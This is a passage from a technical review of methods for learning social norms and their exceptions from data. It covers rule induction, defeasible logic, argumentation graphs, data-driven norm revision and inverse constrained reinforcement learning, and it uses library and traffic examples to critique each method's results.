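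Accurate labels can make up for scarce data. If a librarian correctly marks every case as permitted or forbidden, the learner can tell violations from exceptions, and a single permitted shout proves that the rule against shouting has an exception. The learner still has to work out what the exception is, because the shout may have come during an alarm, on a Tuesday and from a reader in a hat, and the label doesn't show which of these mattered.

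### Narrowing a rule that forbids too much

Rule induction is a branch of machine learning that produces explicit rules from classified examples. To learn a prohibition, the learner starts with a general rule that covers the forbidden cases, then narrows the rule when a permitted case contradicts it.

Most such algorithms learn from a large, fixed set of examples. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) adapts the approach for a robot that receives instructions one at a time. The robot's norms are prohibitions built from predicates, which are properties or relations that can be true of an object. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" means that the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns. Other predicates describe an object's colour or location. The robot may do anything that no norm forbids.

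Imagine that this robot clears desks in a library. It has four ways to revise its rules:

1. **Someone forbids an action on one object.** A reader tells the robot not to collect Alexis's red mug. The robot starts with a rule against collecting anything and adds conditions, looking for a version that covers the mug but as few permitted objects as possible. If it already knows that it may collect an abandoned red newspaper, "red" is a poor condition and "belongs to somebody" is a good one.
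2. **Someone permits an action on one object.** A reader lets the robot collect Blake's blue cup, which the current rule forbids. The robot looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the cup but as few forbidden objects as possible, such as "belongs to Blake", and subtracts it. The rule now covers things that belong to somebody other than Blake.
3. **Someone states a prohibition.** The robot adds conditions if the new rule would otherwise forbid things that it knows are permitted.
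4. **Someone states a permission.** The robot narrows the permission so that it covers as few forbidden examples as possible, then subtracts it from every existing rule.

The cup shows how little one example settles, because an exception for blue things would have fitted it equally well.

A robot needs only one instruction to learn from a stated rule. It may narrow the rule but never widens it. Tan and colleagues justify this restriction with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it", but almost never means that everybody's stuff is off limits.

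The robot also stores every verdict on an individual object and checks these verdicts before acting, so it can leave Blake's favourite pencil alone without a general rule about pencils.

### When the robot doesn't know the owner

The robot stores a probability for each possible owner of each object. It estimates these from the object's position and colour and from how recently each person handled it. When someone forbids an action, the robot can also reason backwards from its rules to the owner:

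p(A owns it | forbidden) = p(forbidden | A owns it) × p(A owns it) ÷ p(forbidden)

Suppose a robot assigns a 30% probability to a wallet belonging to Alexis, the only person it knows, and its only rule about throwing things away forbids throwing away anything that has an owner. The probability that throwing away the wallet is forbidden is then also 30%. If someone stops the robot from throwing it away, the probability that Alexis owns it rises to 1 × 0.3 ÷ 0.3, or 100%. If the wallet were red and another rule already forbade throwing away red objects, the probability would stay at 30%, because throwing away the wallet would be forbidden whether or not Alexis owned it.

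An unexpected instruction might therefore mean that the robot has the wrong rules or is wrong about ownership. Tan and colleagues use a rough test to decide which is wrong. If more than 10% of people's instructions conflict with the current rules, the robot looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

This makes rare exceptions hard to learn. Once the robot has received a few dozen instructions, an exception that covers 2% of cases will seldom push the conflicts above 10%. The robot will store the verdict on each exempt object but won't infer the general exception.

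### How well did the robot learn?

The main experiments used 20 simulated blocks and three people, each of whom owned five blocks. The robot had to learn three norms: don't throw away owned blocks, don't pick up person 2's blocks, and don't collect red blocks. Tan and colleagues gave it correct verdicts on some blocks and averaged the results over 100 trials. In the uncertain condition, the robot was only 40% to 80% sure of ownership.

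| Share of verdicts given | Owners certain: accuracy / F1 | Owners uncertain: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% / 0.995 | 88.9% / 0.840 |
| 50% | 94.5% / 0.875 | 84.2% / 0.724 |
| 25% | 78.7% / 0.523 | 76.1% / 0.519 |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have an accuracy of 58.3% and an F1 score of 0. A stronger baseline is a robot that refuses to throw anything away but allows everything else. Because three-quarters of the blocks were owned, it would be right about 75% of the time, with an average F1 of about 0.29. Given a quarter of the verdicts, the learner was barely more accurate than this second baseline, although its F1 score shows that it had learned something about which blocks were off limits.

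Inferring owners from the rules didn't help in these tests. The robot identified owners with 90.4% accuracy without this inference and 89.7% when it used rules it had learned. Tan and colleagues explain that the robot received the true owners along with the verdicts, which left little to infer.

In another test, the robot had to collect or throw away all 20 blocks, and it was corrected whenever it wrongly acted or wrongly held back. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes on each task. A robot that treated everything as allowed would make 8.75 mistakes when collecting and 15 when throwing away. But a robot that refused to throw anything away would make only five mistakes on the second task, one for each unowned block. The learner, though, had to find out from its own mistakes that it was not allowed to throw away most of the blocks.

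The researchers also filmed a physical Baxter robot in three scenes but reported no scores for them. In one, the user stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", and it then left the other red objects alone because it predicted that they were his too. In another, a second person asked it to throw away the first user's object. It refused, then complied once that person claimed to be the sole owner.

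None of the norms in the simulation had an exception, so the results don't show how well the algorithm finds exceptions. The robot learned only from what people told it about its own actions, but Tan and colleagues suggest that a future version could learn by watching how others treat objects.

### Giving the exception its own rule

Tan and colleagues' robot builds an exception into the conditions of the general rule. A learner can instead leave the general rule unchanged and add another rule that overrides it, as in defeasible logic, where further information can overturn a conclusion. A theory in this logic is a set of rules ordered by strength, and the strongest applicable rule determines the conclusion.

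*Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (Johnston and Governatori, 2003) gives a small criminal-law example. The weakest rule is a presumption of innocence. Evidence of guilt defeats that presumption, and an alibi defeats the evidence. A "defeater", which can block a conclusion but can't establish one, ranks between the evidence and the alibi. In this example, the defeater is the lack of a motive, which blocks a finding of guilt without proving innocence.

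Their algorithm, HeRO, learns such theories from decided cases. It starts with no rules. In each round it considers possible rules at every position in the order and adds the one with the largest gain:

gain = cases the new rule corrects − cases it spoils

HeRO saves time by using the fact that adding a condition to a rule can't increase the number of cases it corrects. If a rule would correct only ten cases, adding conditions to it can't produce a gain of more than ten.

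Suppose a librarian has judged 100 instances of talking, and the log mentions an alarm only when one rings. The librarian allowed all 60 in the café. Of the 40 in the reading room, 33 happened with no alarm and were forbidden, 5 happened during real alarms and were permitted, and 2 happened during announced tests of the alarm and were forbidden. HeRO would proceed as follows:

| Rule added, from weakest to strongest | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain |
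|---|---|---|---|
| Talking is permitted | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| In the reading room, it is forbidden | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| During an alarm, it is permitted | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| During a test, it is forbidden | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last rule is an exception to an exception. It is too broad because it forbids talking in the café during a test. The log contains no such case, so nothing in the data leads HeRO to choose a longer rule that mentions the reading room.

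Johnston and Governatori tested HeRO on 1,000 artificial records generated from a theory with exceptions. HeRO recovered a logically equivalent theory within half a second, with five rules instead of the original four. On 125 real credit applications, it reproduced 97% of the decisions with 16 rules. DefGen, a program that built its rules from mined associations, reproduced 87% with 46 rules. These percentages measure how well the rules fit the records, and the researchers mention no separate test on new applications.

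Their test of HeRO on a fictional welfare benefit shows that high accuracy can hide missing exceptions. Pensioners qualified for help with hospital visits if they met six conditions, and the data included 52 irrelevant features. HeRO reached 99.8% accuracy with six rules but missed the requirement to have paid contributions in four of the last five years. Its accuracy was 82% on a second dataset designed to test each condition separately. A neural network scored up to 99.25% on the original data and 77% on the second dataset.

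Finding the smallest set of rules that fits the cases is also computationally hard. In *An algorithm for the induction of defeasible logic theories from databases*, Johnston and Governatori prove that every consistent set of cases has a theory that fits it, but that deciding whether one exists within a given size is NP-complete. HeRO picks the best next rule at each step, so it may not find the smallest theory.

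### Learning exceptions by swapping the examples

Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, present a learner that finds exceptions by applying the same procedure to its own mistakes. On the librarian's log, with forbidden cases as the positive examples, it would work like this:

1. It looks for the condition that best separates forbidden cases from permitted ones, and finds "in the reading room". This covers all 35 forbidden cases and 5 permitted ones.
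2. It swaps the two groups, so that the 5 permitted cases become the positive examples, and looks for a rule that describes them. It finds "during an alarm", which also covers the 2 forbidden cases during tests.
3. It swaps the groups again and finds that "during a test" describes those 2 cases.

The result is one rule with nested exceptions. Talking is forbidden in the reading room unless there is an alarm, but it is still forbidden there if the alarm is a test. Because the test only cancels the exception for alarms, this version doesn't forbid talking in the café.

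A setting called the exception ratio determines when the learner stops adding conditions to a rule and starts looking for exceptions. At 0.5, it switches once the rule covers at most half as many permitted cases as forbidden ones. At zero, it keeps adding conditions as long as they help. On a standard set of census records, Wang and Gupta obtained 13 rules in about 10 seconds with a ratio of 0.5, and hundreds in about 10 minutes with a ratio of zero.

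If no rule describes the contrary cases, they may be errors. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017), which introduced the original FOLD algorithm, proposes listing such cases individually, which helps to identify noisy data. This is a sensible way to separate exceptions from stray violations, but it can fail when there are few contrary cases. If a log records a thousand unrelated features, each present in 2% of cases, two random violations will share at least one feature about a third of the time. The learner could then mistake the shared feature for an exception.

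Researchers still use this family of algorithms. *FOLD-RM* (2022) extends it to more than two categories, which could in principle let a learner sort actions into obligatory, optional and forbidden. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) uses FOLD-R++, citing its proven effectiveness. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (2024) also proposes general rules before looking for exceptions, but represents them as arguments.

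### Separate rules or longer conditions?

For a single exception, the choice hardly matters, since "unless there is an alarm" and "when there is no alarm" give the same verdicts.

Longer conditions become unwieldy when exceptions have several conditions of their own. Suppose readers may talk if there is an alarm and they are near an exit. Subtracting this exception from the rule of silence leaves two prohibitions, one for when there is no alarm and one for when the reader isn't near an exit. Another exception with two conditions would split each of these again. Ten such exceptions could turn one rule into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rules, while a learner that stored the exceptions separately would need 11.

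On the other hand, a person can understand a rule on its own if it states all its conditions, but to understand a rule that other rules may defeat, they must read those rules too.

The two forms can also differ when information is missing. In the welfare example, HeRO's six rules granted the benefit by default and listed reasons to refuse it. An equally accurate version with only three rules refused the benefit by default. It granted the benefit to a spouse who was in the country, old enough and not too wealthy, unless the patient was an in-patient and the hospital was too close. If nothing is known about an applicant, the six-rule theory would grant the benefit and the three-rule theory would refuse it. Because both theories fit the records equally well, someone has to decide which default is safer.

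HeRO learns the strength of its rules from cases. When people state their norms in words, a learner can instead apply a general principle. In the system described in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024), if someone says "Do not help me cook" and later says "Help me cook these vegetables", the second statement creates an exception to the first because it is later and more specific. A learner that only observes behaviour has no such statements to compare.

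### Obligations from demonstrations alone

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2025 to learn norms without anyone marking examples. Their agent watches demonstrators who always obey the norms, and it interprets what it sees as follows:

- If every demonstrator does the same thing in a given state, that action is obligatory.
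- If demonstrators do different things in that state, each of those actions is permitted.
- Any action that nobody has taken there is forbidden, unless the agent has other evidence.

Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket where the agent had to walk to the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the agent had learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 relevant floor squares. Few of these are likely to be real norms, because the demonstrator was a program that lost a point for every step and so had learned to take short routes. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that the agent may mistake the best action for an obligatory one.

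The restrictions made learning the task much faster. The agent reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its training, while an unrestricted learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. But the comparison leaves out the demonstrator's own training, which took 2,500 episodes with penalties for violations.

The agent can also learn more general obligations by comparing complete shopping trips. It finds places that all the trips visited and looks for facts that changed between one such place and the next. From two trips, it inferred that shoppers must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. It describes these obligations without referring to particular squares, so they could apply in another shop.

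This adds a quick way to propose obligations but doesn't learn their exceptions. If one demonstrator left a square by a different route during a fire alarm, and the agent recorded only locations, it would conclude that both routes were always permitted. If it also recorded alarms, it would treat the same square during an alarm as a new state and have no information about what to do there until it saw a demonstration.

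Forbidding everything unfamiliar is cautious, but an agent must still act when it reaches an unfamiliar state. The opposite error is to assume that a familiar permission still holds there. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) describes a learner trained only on demonstrations of careful drivers entering a crossing on green when no pedestrian was near. It never flagged a car that entered on green with a pedestrian on the crossing, because the demonstrations contained no such case and the learner relied mainly on the green light. The paper proposes combining the demonstrations with a written rule.

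### The words and the verdicts come first

All these methods need a vocabulary that includes the feature that the exception depends on. If the log left out alarms, a permitted shout and a forbidden one could look identical. HeRO requires consistent records, so someone would have to delete both cases, keep only the more recent one or mark the situation as having no known answer, and any of these would hide the exception.

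The more features a learner considers, the more contexts can fit the departures by chance. If it considers every pair of a thousand features, it has about 500,000 possible contexts. In the original example, four departures would then no longer make the right pair more likely than not, and five would favour it by less than 4 to 1.

Rule induction also needs examples correctly marked as permitted or forbidden. Scheutz and Little avoid the need for explicit marks only by assuming that everything their demonstrators do is permitted. In an ordinary log, some departures from the norm are violations that nobody punished, and a learner that treated them as permitted would infer exceptions that don't exist.

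## If the norm is already known, how can its exceptions be learned?

Most drivers could state the rule against stopping in the middle of the road, but few could list all the circumstances in which they may or should stop there. According to Alcaraz, people who write norms for software agents face the same difficulty, and finding the reasons that suspend a norm or bring it back into force may be harder than writing the norm itself. Some methods therefore take a norm as given and use data only to learn its exceptions or how it should change.

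Learning exceptions takes much less work when the norm is already known. Cranefield and Dhiman's search had to find an exception together with the norm it modified. With a known norm, a learner can score each possible exception directly by counting the departures from the norm that it accounts for. The learner also doesn't need a plan library or have to determine whether the norm is an obligation or a prohibition.

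### Exceptions as attacks on an argument

*An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* (Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc, 2025) introduced ARIA to explain the decisions of programs whose workings nobody can inspect. Alcaraz later applied it to norms in a thesis.

ARIA uses formal argumentation, which represents reasons as points in a graph and conflicts between them as arrows called attacks. Each value of each attribute in ARIA's table of situations becomes an argument, so "pedestrian = yes" and "pedestrian = no" are separate arguments. ARIA then adds two more:

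- The target, written τ, stands for taking the action that the table tracks.
- A helper argument, written λ, can attack only the target. Any argument that attacks λ therefore counts in favour of the action.

The finished graph, called the universal graph, contains the attacks for all situations. To predict what the agent will do in one situation, ARIA keeps τ, λ and the arguments that are true there, and removes the rest. It then works out the grounded extension, which is the most cautious set of arguments that a reasoner could accept:

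1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

If the target is in the resulting set, ARIA predicts that the agent will take the action.

### Learning when to stop for a pedestrian

Suppose a camera records 100 cars on a road where drivers must not stop. The user chooses "driving on" as the target action to track, so the target on its own represents compliance with the norm.

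| Pedestrian crossing? | Officer waving cars on? | Number of cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80 | Drove on |
| No | Yes | 2 | Drove on |
| Yes | No | 14 | Stopped |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | Drove on |

The two attributes give four arguments, and τ and λ bring the total to six. ARIA begins with a graph that contains only the target. It then considers graphs that differ from the current one by a single attack, and continues from the graph with the lowest score:

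score = wrong predictions + number of attacks ÷ (number of arguments)²

Here are some of the graphs it would consider:

| Graph | Wrong predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 14 | 14 |
| Officer attacks target | 20 | 20.03 |
| Pedestrian attacks target | 4 | 4.03 |
| Pedestrian attacks target, officer attacks pedestrian | 0 | 0.06 |

The last graph predicts every case correctly, so the search stops. When there is a pedestrian but no officer, nothing attacks the pedestrian argument. ARIA accepts it and rejects the target, so the car stops. When an officer is waving cars on, ARIA accepts the officer argument and rejects the pedestrian argument. The target then has no attackers left, and the car drives on.

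The officer's signal is an exception to an exception, and the graph needs only one extra arrow to represent it. If a child running into the road overrides the officer's signal, another arrow can represent that. The graph also provides a reason for each prediction. The car drives past the pedestrian because the officer's signal defends the target, and it stops when nothing defeats the pedestrian's presence as a reason to stop.

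In this graph, the officer's signal attacks only the pedestrian argument, so it wouldn't cancel any other reason to stop. If a red light also attacked the target, the graph would predict that a car facing a red light, a pedestrian and a waving officer would stop. If drivers in fact obey the officer and ignore the light, ARIA can learn this only from a table that includes such a case.

### One stray driver can create an exception

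A different graph would fit the same table. In this graph, λ attacks the target, and "pedestrian = no" and "officer = yes" each attack λ. Cars then stop by default, and drive on if there is no pedestrian or an officer waves them through. ARIA selects the original graph because it has two attacks instead of three.

But the preference for fewer attacks only breaks ties. All the attacks in a graph together add less than one point to its score, so a graph with one fewer error is always chosen, however complicated it is. Suppose a pedestrian crossed on only one wet day, and the driver failed to stop. Letting "wet" attack the pedestrian argument would remove that error, so ARIA would produce a norm under which drivers needn't stop for pedestrians on wet days. In Cranefield and Dhiman's method, by contrast, an exception had to explain enough behaviour to overcome its low prior probability.

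Alcaraz and colleagues consider noise resistance not very relevant to their purpose, because a program usually makes the same decision in the same situation. That is reasonable for explaining a program, but not for learning norms from human drivers.

### Accuracy and running time

Alcaraz's thesis compares ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that doesn't produce readable rules. Each method learned from 70% of the records and predicted the rest, and Alcaraz averaged the results over ten runs. ARIA ran for 100 search steps, with numerical measurements divided into six intervals. The thesis also tests two variants. The n-ARIA variant adds arguments for the absence of a value, which lets the graph express more conditions. The bipolar variant lets arguments support as well as attack one another.

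| Dataset | Records | SVM | ARIA | n-ARIA | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 435 | 95.6% | 95.7% | – | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 95.1% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 57.8% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 96.0% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Wine | 178 | 99.1% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 383 | 93.5% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

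The votes are already recorded as yes or no, so n-ARIA would add nothing there.

ARIA averages 91.5% and the SVM 89.5%, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. On the other five datasets, the SVM averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. Alcaraz says only that the SVM comes from a common Python library, and an SVM can do badly on mixed medical measurements if nobody adjusts its settings or rescales the data. The results suggest that ARIA produces a graph people can read with little or no loss of accuracy on most of these datasets.

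In the 2025 tests on the first three datasets, 100 steps of ARIA took no more than three minutes. The n-ARIA variant usually took over three times as long as ARIA, and the bipolar version sometimes took three times as long as n-ARIA. The graphs for votes and breast cancer had about 10 attacks on average, and those for heart disease about 25.

The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of attributes. Dividing each of the 13 measurements in the heart disease data into six intervals gives 78 arguments. A graph with 25 attacks can contain 26 arguments, and most of the 78 could attack each of them. A single step could therefore involve scoring about 2,000 new graphs on 212 training records.

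### Are the learned attacks the group's real exceptions?

High accuracy on these datasets is poor evidence that ARIA can find exceptions to norms, because whether a tumour is malignant or a flower is an iris doesn't depend on any norm. Even with the voting data, the learner predicts a politician's party, not what anyone ought to do. Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't reflect how an agent makes decisions.

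They also tried ARIA on 600 decisions by a program that had learned to play blackjack. With "stand" (take no more cards) as the target, the graph showed that the program stood on 17 or more but took another card on 16 if the dealer had 7, 8 or 10. These cases have the same form as exceptions to a norm, but they are part of a strategy for winning. The dealer's 9 was missing, perhaps because the data didn't include that case. Someone who read the graph as a set of rules might conclude that the program treated a 9 differently.

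The test closest to a moral question used 200 simplified records from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. ARIA and the bipolar version both reached 98.4% accuracy on the same test cases, but their explanations for the same choice differed.

In one scenario, the car could spare two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. Both graphs led to sparing the two. ARIA's explanation was that they were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way. The bipolar graph's explanation included only the legal crossing, and nothing in that graph could override it. So only ARIA's graph allows children to create an exception to sparing people who obey the law, and since the two graphs are equally accurate, their accuracy gives no reason to believe one over the other.

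For these reasons, the graph works best as a list of questions for someone who knows the group. A person can check ten attacks in a few minutes, but most other rule learners, according to Alcaraz and colleagues, produce large sets of rules, usually more than a hundred on data such as the heart disease records.

### Editing a rule to fit a designer's examples

A learner can also change the norm itself. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) describes an early version of this approach, a program that helps a designer correct a set of formal rules. The designer writes use cases, each giving a sequence of events and the outcome the rules should produce. If the current rules produce a different outcome, the program looks for the smallest revision that fixes them, counting each deleted rule, added fact, and added or deleted condition as one edit. For example,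 it can turn "birds fly" into "birds fly unless they are penguins" with a single edit.

Corapi and colleagues demonstrated the method on rules for a file-sharing system. The designer invents the use cases, so the learned exceptions reflect what the designer wants, whether or not anyone behaves that way. The designer also has to describe the desired outcome in the same language as the rules, which isn't always possible. For example, a traffic authority wants to prevent collisions, but whether a car collides depends partly on other drivers and the weather, so "do not collide" is a poor norm.

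### Revising a prohibition to serve an objective

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this problem by learning from recorded behaviour. Their method, DDNR, revises prohibitions that have three parts: a condition that triggers the prohibition, a forbidden state, and a deadline when it ends. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. A car doing 80 km/h therefore violates this norm in kilometre 4 but not in kilometre 8.

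An outside evaluator labels each trip good or bad according to whether it served the system's objectives. DDNR doesn't know what the objectives are. It looks for a norm that forbids the bad trips and allows the good ones, and measures its success by

accuracy = (good trips allowed + bad trips forbidden) ÷ all trips.

It can relax or tighten any part of the norm:

| Part of the norm | Relaxed version | Tightened version |
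|---|---|---|
| Applies to cars from kilometre 2 | Applies to cars from kilometre 4 | Applies to trucks as well |
| Forbids speeds over 70 km/h | Forbids speeds over 80 km/h | Forbids speeds over 60 km/h |
| Ends at kilometre 7 | Ends at kilometre 5 | Ends at kilometre 9 |

DDNR can also "alter" a norm by combining both kinds of change, such as raising the speed limit but extending it to trucks.

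Relaxing a norm is the closest DDNR comes to adding an exception. Its formulas can't include "not", so they can't express "unless the vehicle is an ambulance". To exempt ambulances, DDNR would have to name the vehicles that the norm still covers.

The result is a norm that would serve the objective, whether or not anybody holds it. In the highway experiments, a trip was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second. A speed limit that separated good trips from bad might be useful even if no driver knew of it. If a library's objective were to lend more books, and talking made no difference to lending, the labels would provide no grounds for DDNR to keep the rule of silence, even if readers strongly believed in it.

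DDNR could identify existing norms if the labels came from a different source. Dell'Anna and colleagues allow the evaluator to be a person, so a librarian could label each visit as acceptable or unacceptable. DDNR would then search for the prohibition that best matched the librarian's labels.

### Why finding a perfect revision is hard

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* that finding a single norm of this kind is NP-complete. They show that a fast method for finding such a norm would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

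The proof turns the clauses into traces. It uses a state s that triggers the prohibition and a state t that the prohibition forbids. Each variable also has two states of its own, one for "true" and one for "false". The unknown part of the norm is which of these states count as deadlines, since a deadline between s and t prevents a violation. The labelled traces then force the following choices:

1. The trace s, t is bad, so the norm must forbid t after s.
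2. The trace s, A-false, A-true, t is good, so at least one of A's two states must be a deadline.
3. The trace s, A-false, t, s, A-true, t is bad, so A's two states can't both be deadlines. Exactly one of them is, and this gives A its truth value.
4. For the clause above, the trace s, A-true, B-false, C-true, t is good. At least one of its three middle states must be a deadline, which means that the clause is satisfied.

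A few more traces stop the learner from using the states in other ways. A norm that fits every trace then exists if and only if some choice of truth values satisfies every clause.

Dell'Anna and colleagues also prove that finding a norm within a given number of changes of an existing one is NP-complete. If enough changes are allowed, the existing norm can be turned into any other, so the revision problem includes the problem of finding a norm from scratch. Knowing the norm at the start therefore doesn't make a perfect answer easy to find in the worst case.

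For some sets of traces, no obligation or prohibition of this kind classifies every trace correctly. If the trace a, b, c is good and a, a, b, c is bad, these norms can't separate the two because they can't distinguish one occurrence of an event from several in a row. For the same reason, they couldn't express a park rule that tolerates one piece of litter but not two in a row.

### Trying nearby norms on a simulated highway

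DDNR looks for improvements near the current norm, without guaranteeing a perfect answer. To relax the norm, for example, it examines trips that violated the norm. It uses facts from the states that triggered the prohibition to narrow the condition, and facts from the forbidden states to narrow what the norm forbids. In the experiments, Dell'Anna and colleagues let it use only the eight nearest values of each numerical feature, such as speed. Limits like this keep the running time polynomial in the number of trips and norms.

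The researchers ran 100 simulations of cars and trucks on a ten-kilometre highway, each with 1,500 vehicles and one randomly chosen speed norm. Three-quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm and the rest ignored it. The original norms had an average accuracy of 54%. Relaxing them raised this to 56%, tightening them to 75%, and altering them to 78%. Picking at random from the possible alterations gave 51%, so most of the gain came from checking the candidates against the data.

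Results on other trips were mixed:

| Trips used for the test | Original norms | Altered norms |
|---|---|---|
| The trips used to revise the norm | 54% | 78% |
| A quarter of the trips, held back during revision | 53% | 78% |
| New trips with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

The held-back trips were an easy test because they took place under the same norm as the trips DDNR learned from. The new trips show how much of the improvement depended on those conditions. Even 59% is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how a norm that forbade nothing would have scored. In the original simulations, that norm would have averaged 52.5%, because that was the share of good trips.

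Dell'Anna and colleagues also revised a pair of norms, one on speed and one on minimum distance. Choosing the best version of each separately raised the norms' average accuracy from 50% to 74%. Choosing the versions together raised a stricter score, based on how both norms classify each trip, from 47% to 68%. Separate revision can improve each norm while reducing the number of trips that both classify correctly.

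All these figures measure how well a norm sorts past trips. They don't show what would happen if the authorities enforced the revised norm, since drivers would change their trips in response.

### When the starting norm is wrong

A learner can predict behaviour perfectly and still hold a mistaken norm. Suppose a visitor believes that drivers in a town must not stop on the road, when the only local rule is that they must stop at crossings. Drivers have no reason to stop anywhere else, so they don't. ARIA would report a norm against stopping with an exception for crossings, and its predictions would all be correct. But the visitor supplied the norm against stopping, and nothing in the table shows that anyone would object if a car stopped elsewhere. To find out, the visitor would need to see how people react when a driver stops elsewhere, or ask them.

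A preference for small changes can also keep the revised norm close to a bad original. If the limit is 10 km/h and the best limit would be 40, the eight nearest speeds that DDNR considers might go no higher than 24. Repeated revision could in principle reach 40, but it brought no further improvement in Dell'Anna and colleagues' experiments.

The starting norm can also distort the data. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit so low that it causes a traffic jam. Every driver obeys the limit, but every trip is slow and therefore bad. The data then contain only bad trips that the norm allows, so DDNR can only make the norm stricter, although the authorities should raise the limit.

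In at least one of their simulations, revision produced an extreme norm. Accuracy rose by 88 percentage points, from at most 12% to at least 98%. Since none of the original norms wrongly forbade more than 16% of trips, at least 72% of the trips in that simulation must have been bad ones that the original norm allowed. The revised norm must have forbidden nearly all of them. It was almost perfectly accurate because it banned most of the trips drivers had made, but there was no evidence that they could have made better trips under it.

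Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under several different norms, and possibly under none. A traffic authority can do that by changing the speed limit for a month, but a newcomer trying to learn a group's norms usually can't suspend them to see what happens.

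## How can a norm be told apart from a preference?

A library visitor can reach the reading room by cutting through the archive or by taking the stairs, which is slower. She takes the stairs on all ten of her visits. The library may forbid visitors to enter the archive, or she may dislike the smell of old paper. Both explanations fit her ten visits and predict that she will take the stairs on the eleventh. The difference matters to a newcomer who likes the smell, because he can cut through the archive unless the library forbids it.

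A method that models only routines, such as ROTE (Jha and colleagues, 2025), can predict this reader's behaviour perfectly without showing whether it reflects a norm or a preference. Researchers have tried two ways to tell them apart. One is to assume that the observer already knows what people want, so that a detour those wants don't explain points to a constraint. The other is to watch many people with different desires and look for restrictions they share.

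### Ten trips the long way round

Let the archive route cost the reader 1 and the stairs 2. A standard model of choice, the softmax, assumes that people favour cheaper options without always taking them:

p(route) = e^(−β × cost) ÷ the sum of e^(−β × cost) over all available routes

The number β measures how closely people stick to the easiest option. With β = 1, a reader who is free to choose takes the stairs with probability e⁻² ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 0.27, and takes them ten times in a row with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁶. If a rule keeps her out of the archive and she obeys it, the stairs are her only route, so the probability is 1. Ten trips by the stairs are therefore about 500,000 times more likely if she is obeying the rule than if she is choosing freely.

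This result depends entirely on the costs. If the stairs have a view that is worth 6 to her, their net cost is −4 and she will take them 99.3% of the time. Even with no rule, the probability that she takes them on all ten trips is then 94%, and a stronger preference would bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. An observer who didn't know about the view would still calculate odds of 500,000 to 1 in favour of a rule, and more trips would increase this unjustified confidence.

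In this model, a strict prohibition has the same effect on behaviour as an infinite dislike, so the observer needs information from outside the model to tell them apart.

### Assuming that the observer knows what people want

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what reward an agent is pursuing from the agent's behaviour. The program in Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead starts with the reward and looks for constraints that would explain why the agent doesn't earn more of it. Researchers now call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

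The program applies the softmax to whole trips. If a candidate constraint rules out trips with a combined probability of p, each remaining trip becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as probable. For N observed trips that all respect the constraint, the likelihood rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − p))ᴺ.

In the library, the archive route has a probability of 0.73, so ten trips by the stairs give 3.7¹⁰, or about 500,000, as before. The best constraint is the one that rules out the largest share of expected behaviour without ruling out anything the agent did. Oren and Meneguzzi's plan recognition method also looks for things agents could have done but didn't, though it gives an avoided short cut no more weight than an avoided detour.

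Taken literally, this principle would forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore allow the program to forbid only one place, one action or one feature of the environment at a time. The program adds the constraint with the largest p, recalculates, and stops when another constraint would hardly improve the fit. Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, but two constraints chosen this way rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and longer lists rule out at least about 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

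In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, the program received 100 simulated trips from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and a forbidden place. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten trips and a lax stopping rule, it could fit those trips closely by adding constraints that didn't exist.

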